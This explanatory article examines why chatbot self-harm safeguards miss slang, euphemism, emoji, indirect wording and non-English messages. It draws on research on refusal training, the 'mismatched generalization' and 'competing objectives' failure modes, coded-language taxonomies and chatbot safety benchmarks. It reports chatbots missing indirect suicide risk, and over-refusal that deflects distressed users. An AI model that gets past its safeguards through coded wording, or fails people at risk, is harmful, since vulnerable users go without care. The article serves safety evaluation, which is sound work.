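# Why self-harm safeguards in language models miss slang, euphemism, indirect wording and languages other than English

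## What is refusal training, and how can it generalize too narrowly?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Developers train these models to withhold methods of suicide and self-injury and to guide people in distress towards help. This protection appears to work best when a person names the danger outright in plain English, and less well with slang, misspellings, hints and many other languages, even where the model can interpret the message correctly. A likely reason is that developers first build a model's general abilities from an enormous range of text, then train its safety behaviour on a much smaller set of examples.

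### How a model learns to refuse

The first stage is pretraining. A developer runs the model over a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model has picked up grammar, facts, dozens of languages and the habits of internet forums, including jargon and odd spellings, without anyone choosing these abilities individually. Pretraining doesn't teach the model to withhold information, so a model that has only been pretrained will continue a dangerous request much as it would continue a recipe.

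Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It usually starts with supervised examples, where developers pair each harmful prompt with a safe reply and train the model to reproduce that reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reviews early work showing that adding such pairs to ordinary training data made models much safer without hurting their general ability. For self-harm, clinicians may write the safe replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, some of whom wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health while others rated the answers of different models.

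No set of examples covers every conversation, so developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and each reply is scored. When the scores are based on human preferences, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to give preferred replies higher scores, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic described using a mixture of such preference data and data it generated from its own ideas about Claude's character. When monitoring later finds harmful replies, Anthropic can revise the reward model.

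The scores can also be based on written rules. Anthropic has a "constitution" for this purpose. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must use judgement in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. This gap between the written rules and what a model has learned matters a good deal for wordings that no rule-writer thought of.

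Many products add separate classifiers around the model. These are smaller AI models that scan a conversation and sort it into categories such as "possible suicide risk" and "no concern". On Claude.ai, a classifier flagging possible risk brings up a banner with helplines. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that break the model's safety training, but it admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some had slipped through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. So a bad outcome may come from a classifier rather than the model's training.

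### Where the training stops short

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) name two ways safety training fails. The first, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model can read some inputs that it never learned to treat with care, and it answers them as it would harmless ones. The second, competing objectives, occurs when a model's training to be helpful or follow instructions outweighs its training to be safe. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some requests bring these aims into conflict.

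A hotel receptionist can illustrate the difference between mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Suppose a manager uses only English examples to train a receptionist, who also speaks French, never to give callers a guest's room number. If a caller asks in French and the receptionist reads out the number, that is mismatched generalization, because the receptionist can take calls in French but has learned to apply the rule only in English. If another caller begs in English and the receptionist gives in, knowing the rule but also under orders to please every caller, the cause is competing objectives. A real receptionist would hardly ever make the first mistake, because a person who hears the rule also understands the reason for it, and the reason still applies in French. It is much harder to tell whether refusal training teaches a model anything like a reason, or only a response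 to certain kinds of wording.

Wei and colleagues studied people trying to defeat safeguards, and the models they tested, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long out of date. But neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization depends, by definition, on the user's motives. A teenager who writes about self-injury in the slang of an online group may just be using the words that friends use, and the message can still fall outside the safety training. Wei and colleagues also doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem. Competing objectives result from the goals developers set for training, which do not change with model size. Mismatched generalization could even get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training must cover. They recommended keeping safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

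*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how refusal spreads beyond the examples in the training set. Each time training adjusts a model to refuse one prompt, *x*, it also changes the model's behaviour on every other prompt, *x′*. The size of that change depends on K(*x′*, *x*), which measures how similar the two prompts are for the model at that moment in training. Harmful prompts are very similar to one another by this measure, so a refusal learned on one carries over to the rest. It also spreads to prompts that merely look harmful, because they are very similar to the harmful ones. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing even entirely normal prompts reached about 10%.

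The paper is about this overshoot, but the same relation implies that training can also undershoot. Coded language uses words, spellings or symbols whose sensitive meaning is clear to a group but not from the surface form. If a message in coded language has a low K with the direct English prompts in the training set, learning to refuse those prompts will barely change the model's reply to it, however many there are. We can't tell from the formula which phrases are near the training prompts and which are far away, so we have to test them.

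The form of the approved replies may further narrow what a model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a typical safety reply into a refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale for it, and traces a significant share of mistaken refusals to the statement. Stock openings made models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the opening contained no explicit refusal. Learning to link certain surface features with a certain opening line is a poor substitute for understanding why a request is dangerous.

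Refusal training also leaves the model's underlying knowledge intact. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, found that models refused more sensitive questions after safety training, but the answers they still gave did not get worse. The mean accuracy score of those answers on the most sensitive questions rose from about 0.48 before the training to about 0.66 after it. The subject is remote from suicide, but the finding is consistent with the idea that refusal blocks access to knowledge the model still has, and so protects users only when it is triggered. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a broadly similar gap in current frontier models, whose refusals in chat do not always carry over to controlling a robot.

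A safeguard may fail for two reasons. In a recognition failure, the model does not detect that a message signals danger. In an action failure, the model detects the danger, as shown by its internal activations or its reply, but does not respond as it should. The two can look identical from the outside, so some researchers examine the model's activations. They have found a "refusal direction" there. Adding it makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes refusal less likely.

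### Why self-harm is an unusual category

Most refusal categories concern danger to other people. If a user asks for help with a weapon, refusing is mostly sufficient because the potential victims are not in the conversation. With suicide and self-injury, the person asking is the person at risk, and a refusal alone leaves them in the same danger. A good reply has to withhold methods, recognize the distress and connect the person to help. A refusal alone withholds methods but may do neither of the other two.

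OpenAI's rules judge a refusal more harshly when the user is suicidal than when the user threatens violence. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) graded a curt refusal to a user who announced a wish to shoot someone as having only "minor issues". For a user who admitted to suicidal thoughts, it graded three replies as violations: one that declined to discuss them and changed the subject, one that began by disclaiming any therapeutic role and went straight to a hotline number, and one that offered cheerful remarks about how much there is to live for. The approved reply acknowledged the person's feelings before giving the crisis line.

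OpenAI's rules also required the supportive approach whenever context strongly suggests a credible risk, "even if suicidal or self-injurious intent is not stated explicitly". In one example, a user mentions a lost job and unpaid rent, then asks where to buy an everyday item. A reply that expresses sympathy and then names some shops violates the rules. When someone asks directly for a method, the model can identify the forbidden topic from the request and withhold the information without any insight into the person. Indirect wording is ordinary language that implies risk without naming suicide or self-injury. Because nothing in such a request is forbidden in itself, the model has to recognize the distress to know that it should withhold anything. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same point about requests that look ordinary alone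 but carry a different meaning after earlier signs of distress.

Connecting the person to help usually means a crisis referral, a reply that directs them to a helpline, emergency service or other human help. Such a reply can follow the rules and still achieve little. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that her parents and therapist did not know about, and the chatbot had recommended professional help and 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with suicidal intent needs a connection to a human trained to assess risk, which chatbots do not provide. After testing Claude with topics that teenagers bring to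 it, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, said that general-purpose assistants often misjudge when to inform, listen or refer.

### Missed risk and over-refusal

A model can make two opposite errors. It can miss the risk and treat a message from a person in danger as routine, or it can over-refuse, declining or deflecting a message that called for an answer or a conversation. Over-refusal is an annoyance for novelists and researchers, but it also leaves people in distress with only a phone number when they wanted to talk.

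Reducing the number of harmful requests a model complies with tends to increase the number of harmless ones it refuses, and vice versa. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) varied the harmless prompts used alongside harmful ones in safety training. When the harmless prompts had less in common with the phrases that trigger refusals, the model complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. It had learned a wider boundary for refusal, which included innocent requests that happened to share trigger words. For self-harm, training a model to react to more words will catch some people it now misses, but will also put off others who use the same words innocently.

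Developers therefore need to measure both errors, and Anthropic has done so. In its December 2025 tests on single messages, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests with clear risk and refused at most 0.075% of harmless ones. In longer conversations, the rate of appropriate responses fell to 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also built a third group of single messages in which the user's intent was unclear, including indirect expressions of distress, but it published no score for that group. A model can score well on clearly risky and clearly harmless messages and still misjudge the ambiguous ones, which include slang and hints.

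Safeguards can also fail when the wording is explicit. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026 and based on more than 4,000 prompts, found that explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating produced no alerts to parents on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the testers also found that the chatbot did not reliably suggest a hotline or professional help. OpenAI disputed the testing, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked long enough.

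### How many people this concerns

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR calculated that this would be more than 1.35 million people a week, using OpenAI's figure of 900 million users.

Such a low share makes detection hard, as OpenAI acknowledged when it compared the task to testing for a rare disease. For example, among a million weekly users, 1,500 would show explicit signs. A hypothetical detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,485 people at risk and 9,985 who were not, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. That many false alarms is acceptable if an alarm only brings up a banner with a helpline, but it is over-refusal on a large scale if each alarm shuts down the conversation.

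OpenAI's 0.15% estimate covers only users who give explicit signs, so it leaves out anyone who only hints or uses terms an outsider would not recognize. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because the first figure counts users and the second counts messages, subtracting one from the other cannot give the number of people who speak only indirectly. The 0.15% figure can't be treated as a minimum either, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find more real cases, and false alarms push the estimate up. Both figures also depend on how well OpenAI detects risk. If its detection tools have trouble with slang and hints, as the chatbot itself may, the second figure also misses messages written that way.

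## How do people write about suicide and self-injury online?

Many people who write about suicide or self-injury online avoid both terms. They use euphemisms, misspellings, emoji or words that only their group will recognize. Most of this language did not start as a way to deceive chatbots. Researchers were collecting veiled self-injury hashtags from Instagram in 2014, and the best-known social media euphemism for suicide spread in early 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

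### Why people avoid the direct words

Shame and fear of stigma often lead adolescents to keep self-injury secret, but some still post about it online. Brown, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, interviewed 59 young people, with an average age of 16.7, who had posted on Instagram about non-suicidal self-injury (deliberate injury to one's own body without intent to die) within the past month. Coded language lets a teenager tell peers something in a public post that parents and teachers will miss.

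In *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, Sukhija, Mancinelli and colleagues (2025) collected 410 Reddit posts, with their comments, from two self-injury communities. Each post contained at least one of five common slang terms. The researchers sorted the contexts in which the terms appeared into eight themes, and the most frequent were belonging, medical care, and sarcasm or self-deprecation. Moderators of one community deleted posts that broke its formal rules. The other community's founders wanted people to speak more freely, and its moderators intervened far less. Members used the slang in both communities, which suggests that they didn't use it only to get past moderators.

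Sukhija and colleagues could not understand some slang terms until they found a post in which a member had tried to define them. They also had to discard posts that used a slang word in its ordinary sense. Because they searched for slang, their sample cannot show how common it is.

Algospeak is coded language that people use to avoid automated moderation on social platforms. The most familiar example is "unalive". According to Merriam-Webster's *unalive*, the word arose on TikTok and similar platforms among people who did not want their posts flagged or removed. Grammarphobia (2024), a blog about English usage, quotes TikTok examples from as early as January 2021. By the end of that year, the word was so widespread that the American Dialect Society chose it as its Euphemism of the Year.

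Platforms publish no list of forbidden words, so people guess. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of new vocabulary in the journal *American Speech*, describes creators who avoid the obvious terms and, as a precaution, related subjects such as mental health. If they guess wrong, the platform may remove a post or an account. It may also shadow-ban them, showing their posts to fewer people without telling them, which is serious for anyone who makes a living there. Creators who teach sex education or talk about racism use algospeak too, often after a platform has removed a harmless video. Hughes and colleagues compare the practice to thieves' cant and Polari, older codes that let marginal groups talk among themselves.

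A trigger warning meant to protect viewers may put a post at risk of removal. In *Ephemerality as Stigma in Algorithmic Contexts*, Vera and Mohammadi (2026) analysed 973 TikTok videos about self-injury. Videos with trigger warnings, addiction-related language or visible scars were more likely to become unavailable later because either the user or TikTok deleted them.

After a while the avoidance becomes automatic. Hughes and colleagues mention people who censor their words on Tumblr, although the site does not monitor text. In the Associated Press story *Online, 'unalive' means death or suicide* (CKPG Today, 2023), a New Jersey teacher describes pupils who are still learning English and know "unalive" but may never have heard "suicide". A therapist in Washington told the same reporter that clients say "unalive" aloud in sessions.

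Some people also choose milder words to avoid alarming or offending others, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. An 18-year-old student told the Associated Press that young people use such terms to joke about death without sounding harsh. The therapist thought that euphemism could add to the silence and shame around suicide, but that it also made it possible to talk about suicide on social media.

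Words like "unalive" also appear in jokes, so they are poor evidence of danger. In one of Merriam-Webster's examples, a grandmother almost "unalives" someone who forgot to buy bread. Direct terms are weak evidence too. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (2020), a review of earlier research, describes a sample of 500 posts with direct English hashtags for suicide, of which only 19% expressed suicidal intent.

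### Why the vocabulary keeps changing

A coded term becomes much less useful once outsiders recognize it. "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is," Kari Nixon of Whitworth University told NBC News, in a remark about abortion that Hughes and colleagues quote. People then replace the term (vocabulary drift), and outsiders have to work out the new one.

In an early example, Instagram blocked the plain hashtag for self-harm, so users added a letter to it. Megan Moreno, a physician and researcher at Seattle Children's Hospital, told the radio station KNKX that Instagram eventually blocked the longer spelling too, and users lengthened it again.

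In June 2014, Moreno, Ton and colleagues gathered 201 public posts with that third spelling for *Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram* (2016). They noted which other hashtags appeared on the posts and assessed what each one meant and how consistently people used it. They identified ten ambiguous self-injury hashtags, some of them respellings and others everyday words with no visible link to self-injury. Only about a third of the ten triggered Instagram's content advisory, the warning that was supposed to appear before such material.

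The researchers also counted search results at two points in time. Results for one hashtag, the name of a wider community around self-injury and mental illness, rose from about 900,000 to more than 1.5 million. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021), a later review, reports that results for the hashtags grew substantially over 150 days. These are counts of posts, not people, and many of the posts may have concerned other kinds of distress. Still, blocking the plain word clearly had not stopped people from posting about self-injury. Fulcher, Dunbar and colleagues (2020) studied another respelling of the blocked hashtag, and groups that present disordered eating as a goal have varied their spellings in much the same way.

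Warnings were no more reliable in a later sample of self-injury posts from TikTok. *Digital mental health and hidden support* (2025) found no sensitive-content notice on any of them. About 82% of the titles did not mention a mental illness or disorder, and only about a quarter referred to the user's own experience. Emoji appeared in 19% of titles, most often hearts and kisses. Much of the wording was generic and impersonal, with few terms that could go on a blocklist. The paper suggests that indirect or coded language may explain the missing notices, but did not test this.

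Changes in vocabulary matter to a language model because its pretraining data stop at a certain date. The data may contain many thousands of uses of a long-lived term and none of a term that a community adopted last month. Refusal training can also lag, because the people who coined a term may have stopped using it by the time developers add it to their examples.

### Eleven ways to hide a meaning

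New terms often reuse old ways of hiding meaning, which change more slowly than the words themselves. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted coded language by mechanism (how a writer conceals a meaning and how a reader recovers it) rather than by topic or the writer's motive. They started from older classifications and linguistic theory, then revised their taxonomy over four rounds, until a fresh sample of 300 posts required no new class. The final taxonomy has 11 classes and 33 sub-classes.

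Several classes change the form of a word. A writer can alter its spelling ("w33d" for weed), shorten it ("DV" for domestic violence), build a new word from familiar parts ("covidiot") or apply a fixed rule, as in Pig Latin. "Unalive" is a newly built word that adds a common prefix to a common adjective. Sound-alikes instead use words that are pronounced like the intended one, such as "not see" for Nazi.

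Other classes give an ordinary word or phrase a different meaning. A word can have an agreed second meaning, such as "accountant" for sex worker. A nickname can replace a name ("The Rock" for the actor Dwayne Johnson). The researchers group metaphors, which rely on resemblance ("snow" for cocaine), with terms that name something closely associated with the subject. Circumlocution refers to the subject indirectly, sometimes with a stock euphemism such as "passed away" and sometimes with a phrase so vague that readers can understand it only from context. Emoji and other symbols form a separate class. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the watermelon, which many people post to support the Palestinian cause. The remaining class covers switches into another language or script.

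Writers also combine these methods. Of the 1,737 coded expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues found in their main dataset, 257 (14.8%) used more than one.

### How well models find coded language

The dataset consisted of 2,000 English posts, 1,400 of them TikTok captions and 600 from Bluesky. Two trained annotators decided whether each post contained coded language and marked the exact phrase before assigning a mechanism. About 45% of the posts were coded. The researchers had searched for likely terms when they built part of the sample, so this figure is not an estimate of how common coded language is.

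They then gave the same task to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.) Each model did the task without a taxonomy, with the new taxonomy, and with each of four older ones. Every prompt included an instruction to look for coded language and the same four worked examples.

The test measured whether models could find coded phrases, not whether they would respond to the writer with care. It asked models to search for hidden meanings, which people in distress do not begin by asking a chatbot to do. The coded language also covered subjects such as drugs, sex and politics, and the researchers reported no separate score for self-harm.

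The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really were coded) and recall (the share of coded posts that the model flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 separately for coded and uncoded posts and averaged the two. With no taxonomy, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.715 on coded posts and 0.827 on uncoded posts, for an average of 0.771. Nearly nine in ten of the posts it flagged as coded were coded (precision 0.879), but it missed about two in five coded posts (recall 0.603).

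The table below gives this average, along with the share of coded phrases that each model located within the posts.

| Model and test | F1, no taxonomy | F1, new taxonomy | Phrases found, no taxonomy | Phrases found, new taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English | 0.77 | 0.84 | 48% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.82 | 0.83 | 62% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4, English | 0.79 | 0.82 | 53% | 59% |
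| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 0.50 | 0.67 | 12% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Chinese | 0.71 | 0.81 | 36% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4, Chinese | 0.44 | 0.57 | 9% | 24% |

On the English posts, the language models could detect a good deal of coded language without being given a taxonomy. They were right 79% to 82% of the time, compared with about 68% for two conventional classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled posts and then tested on posts with unfamiliar keywords. This is encouraging for coping with drift, but the models often detected that a post was coded without finding every coded phrase in it. Even with the new taxonomy, they missed at least a third of the phrases.

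The taxonomy helped mainly by making the models flag more posts. With it, GPT-5.4 caught 77% of coded posts, up from 60%, and Sonnet 4.6 caught 80%, up from 72%. False alarms also rose, from 7% to 10% of uncoded posts for GPT-5.4 and from 9% to 14% for Sonnet 4.6. Firoozfar and colleagues consider this acceptable for a first screening but not for automatic enforcement. A narrower taxonomy could make results worse, since GPT-5.4 scored lower with two of the four older ones than with none.

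Some mechanisms were much harder to detect than others. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged 83% of the posts that used emoji or other symbols and 80% of those with changed spelling, but only 56% of those that gave an ordinary word or sign a second meaning. With the new taxonomy, that last figure rose to 71%, still the lowest for any mechanism. This is a problem for detecting self-injury slang, some of which consists of everyday words used this way. The researchers used their own taxonomy to assign the mechanisms, which may inflate its results for each one, but that does not explain the low detection rate for reassigned words without it.

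Performance was far worse in Chinese. The researchers ran the same prompts, unadapted, on 800 Google Maps reviews, of which 392 contained coded language and 408 did not. With no taxonomy, Sonnet 4.6 classified 72% of the reviews correctly and GPT-5.4 58%. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest score, 55%, even though a Chinese company makes it. Labeling every review uncoded would have scored 51%. The new taxonomy raised Sonnet 4.6's score to 81%. The reviews also came from a different platform, dealt with different subjects and had different annotators, so the language may account for only part of the drop.

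## Do models miss risk written in slang, misspellings or emoji?

Models miss some risk written in slang, misspellings or emoji, but existing studies don't show how much of the failure comes from the wording. Most studies test whether a model can label a post or explain a phrase, which measures whether it can detect risk but not how it would reply to a person at risk. The few that examine replies don't compare them with replies to a plainly worded version of the same message.

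### Jokes, disclosures and emoji

In *Just a Scratch*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained language models to distinguish serious intent to self-harm from casual mentions, such as a tired person saying that work is killing them. Their dataset has 4,206 Reddit posts, plus 1,000 posts written by ChatGPT-3.5 that they used only for training. Three annotators decided whether each post concerned self-harm and marked the phrases that showed a casual mention or serious intent.

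In one post, someone who has spilled coffee on a keyboard jokes about self-injury as the next step. The annotators marked the phrase as casual, but the same words could be a disclosure if they followed an account of weeks of despair. Emoji can support either reading, since a laughing face may signal a joke or hide pain. The researchers therefore compiled a guide to 100 emoji. It lists each one's usual meaning, its likely meaning in a post about self-harm, and how often it appears with casual or serious remarks (low, medium or high).

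They tested three small open models: Meta's general model Llama 3.1 8B, and Mental-Alpaca and MentalLlama, which other researchers had adapted for mental health. The main task was to classify a post as self-harm or not. In the fullest version, the models also learned to locate the casual and serious phrases, received the emoji guide with each post, and wrote a rationale for their decision. The table gives the F1 score on the main task.

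| Set-up | Llama 3.1 | Mental-Alpaca | MentalLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| A few examples in the prompt | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on post labels | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Trained on post labels, with emoji guide | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Trained on post labels and phrases | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Trained on post labels and phrases, with emoji guide | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

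Most of Llama's improvement, 0.09 out of 0.14, came from ordinary training on labelled posts. Adding the emoji guide to the phrase training raised its score by another 0.04. Emoji carried information, because F1 fell by 2.5% when the researchers moved emoji around or swapped them at random in a fifth of the training posts that contained them.

The models made mistakes in both directions. Before training, Llama classified a metaphorical post about thorns in an "inner garden" as self-harm. Models can evidently also miss risk in posts without slang. Mental-Alpaca and MentalLlama classified a post as unrelated to self-harm although its author wrote openly of struggling with it again. Their rationales cited the post's hopeful tone and focus on recovery.

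The dataset also separates serious and casual language more cleanly than real posts do. Of the 2,499 self-harm posts, 2,488 contained a phrase marked as serious and only 34 contained one marked as casual. All 2,707 other posts contained a casual phrase, and none contained a serious one. Telling casual phrases from serious ones was therefore almost the same task as predicting the main label. Hardly any posts showed someone joking about self-injury and also meaning it, although Sukhija and colleagues found that sarcasm and self-deprecation were among the most common contexts for self-injury slang.

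Emoji also separated the two groups unusually well. The most frequent emoji in self-harm posts appeared 1,337 times in those posts and 56 times in the others, so a model could do well by learning which emoji go with which label. That would help much less in a chat, where the same emoji might have many meanings. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) tested harmful requests in general and found that four older models recognized the intent in 41% to 87% of cases when emoji replaced the sensitive words.

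There is less evidence on misspellings. Firoozfar and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 flagged most posts with altered spelling, but they had prompted it to look for coded language.

### Understanding slang and recognizing its risks

Older models could often explain teenage slang without recognizing how it might be harmful. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions that people born from 2010 onwards use in games, on social media and in videos. They tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, as well as 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators, on what each expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms and what harm it might signal.

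The models explained 58% to 68% of the expressions correctly but recognized the safety risk in only 32.5% to 42.3%. Parents' scores fell just as steeply, from 68% on meaning to 35% on risk, and moderators' fell from 72% to 38%. The models' drop looks like mismatched generalization, but refusal training can't explain the drop among people. Working out how others might misuse a phrase is probably harder than defining it, for both people and models.

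The young people scored 98% on meaning and 92% on risk. They had an advantage, because the researchers judged the models' answers against interpretations that young people had validated. Most of the risks concerned bullying, exclusion and manipulation, and few concerned self-harm. The study did not include plainly worded equivalents of the slang, and both the models and much of the slang are now old.

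Mehta and Giunchiglia also found that the AI systems wrongly flagged expressions common among minority youth communities 23% more often. Adding more slang to a safeguard could increase these errors. Firoozfar and colleagues warn that coded wording does not by itself indicate harmful intent, and that vulnerable people may use it to protect themselves.

### Filters tested on youth conversations

In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five safety classifiers, or filters, on exchanges between young people and chatbots. Their dataset contains 12,449 snippets. About a third came from 15 people aged 13 to 21 in the United States, who chose which of their conversations to share. Language models wrote the rest.

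In the risk category that combined self-harm, grooming and mental health, OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Meta's Llama Guard 3 each missed more than 84% of the risky snippets. Another filter, Aegis, missed 25%. The researchers trained Aegis further on their own data, and the resulting filter, also called YouthSafe, missed 12%.

The category behind the 84% figure also covers what the chatbot says, so the figure does not mean that filters miss five in six suicidal messages. In one snippet that even YouthSafe missed, a teenager recalls being bullied and an AI character asks why the bullies said those things. A filter built to catch overt harm is unlikely to flag that exchange. Across all categories, 91% of the snippets that OpenAI's filter flagged were risky, but it caught fewer than 5% of the risky ones. YouthSafe had an advantage because it was trained on snippets from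 the same sources as the test.

Some of the conversations contain slang, but Yu and colleagues did not write any message both with and without it, so their results cannot separate the effect of slang from that of subtle risks or unfamiliar categories. The training data did affect recall, which fell from 89% to 67% when YouthSafe was trained without the synthetic conversations.

### Current chatbots and teenage texting

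*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested 18 chatbots, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Twelve clinicians helped design the study and write 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager and was told to write short, casual messages with everyday words and shorthand. Another model scored the resulting 32,555 conversations, each up to 20 exchanges long, against 22 safety criteria.

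Chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. Adding a prompt that gave the user's age range and asked for extra care lowered the rate to 24.9%. The prompt cut encouragement of emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond stayed at 52% for indirect suicide risk and near 75% for self-harm. The self-harm criterion requires a chatbot to check for both injury and suicidal intent after recent self-harm, so a sympathetic reply that asks about neither would fail.

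Each scenario had several versions, and Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them, so these percentages do not apply to single messages. On indirect suicide risk without the added prompt, chatbots failed in 225 of 435 cases. The scoring model agreed with most clinicians on 91% of the judgements compared, but most of those judgements concerned whether a criterion applied, and agreement on the quality of replies was weaker.

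*SAFE-Teen* comes close to a controlled comparison. When a chatbot asked about something the teenager had not yet shared, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it with the teenager answering plainly, giving only some details, hinting or denying it. The teenager's situation stayed the same, but the answers differed in how much information they gave, as well as in wording. All the versions used the same casual texting style, so the study cannot show whether formal English would have produced safer replies.

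The researchers also examined the reasoning text that some chatbots save before they reply. When an opening message contained a warning sign, this text identified the sign as a safety concern in 69% of cases, mentioned it without connecting it to a risk in 30%, and omitted it in only 1%. After a full disclosure, the share identified as a concern rose to 89%. Saved reasoning may omit some of what influenced a reply, but it suggests that these chatbots could usually understand the texting style and often failed to connect a detail to a risk. Slang known only to a small community might be much harder for them to understand.

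A smaller test did use unfamiliar slang. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) reports that the company Alice tried coded prompts from eight risk areas on three unnamed free chatbots. All three missed a coded reference to child exploitation. Given a slang request for a farewell message, two chatbots recognized a possible crisis and one treated it as an ordinary writing task. This is weak evidence. Alice sells safety services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, and it did not publish scores or how many times it ran each prompt. Several prompts also combined slang with other vague hints, so a miss may not have been due to the slang.

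### Comparing the same message in plain and coded form

No published study appears to have compared current models' replies to the same self-harm message in plain and coded form. The claim that slang weakens protection therefore rests mainly on detection tests, some of them run on models that developers have long since replaced. The claim is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) compared plain and coded versions of COVID-19 misinformation and found that models generally detected less of it as the coding became heavier. The nearest equivalent for self-harm is *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a set of 10,003 indirect expressions of distress that draws on Singaporean sources and includes local youth language. Some are forum posts in their original wording. Others were rewritten by language models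 for a support chat, a search box or a screening form, with instructions to preserve meaning and severity. Each rewrite changed the setting and the writer's voice, but the dataset does not pair plain wording with coded wording.

It is hard to rewrite a message without changing its meaning. Two of the researchers checked samples of the rewrites and judged that about 10% did not preserve the severity of the original. A paired study would need people who use the slang, including some with lived experience, to write the coded versions. Other readers would then rate the severity of each version separately, and the researchers would discard pairs whose ratings differed.

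They would next send both versions to each model in fresh conversations and grade the replies. The comparison depends on the pairs in which only one version gets a safe reply. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the plain version does, *c* the number in which only the coded version does, and *n* the total number of pairs, then:

loss of protection = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose a model handles both versions safely in 300 of 400 pairs and neither in 30. It handles only the plain version safely in 58 and only the coded version in 12. The rate of safe responses is then (58 − 12) / 400, or 11.5 percentage points, lower for the coded versions. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers would also need to send each version several times to see how much of the difference was due to chance.

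A human or AI grader who doesn't know the slang may approve a reply that ignores a disclosure. Graders should therefore see the plain version beside every reply, without being told which version the model received. Several people should grade each reply, because experts disagree about what a good one contains. Tan and colleagues asked three clinicians and three peer-support practitioners to label the same 30 cases. On average, two members of the same profession agreed on only about half of the labels that either had chosen.

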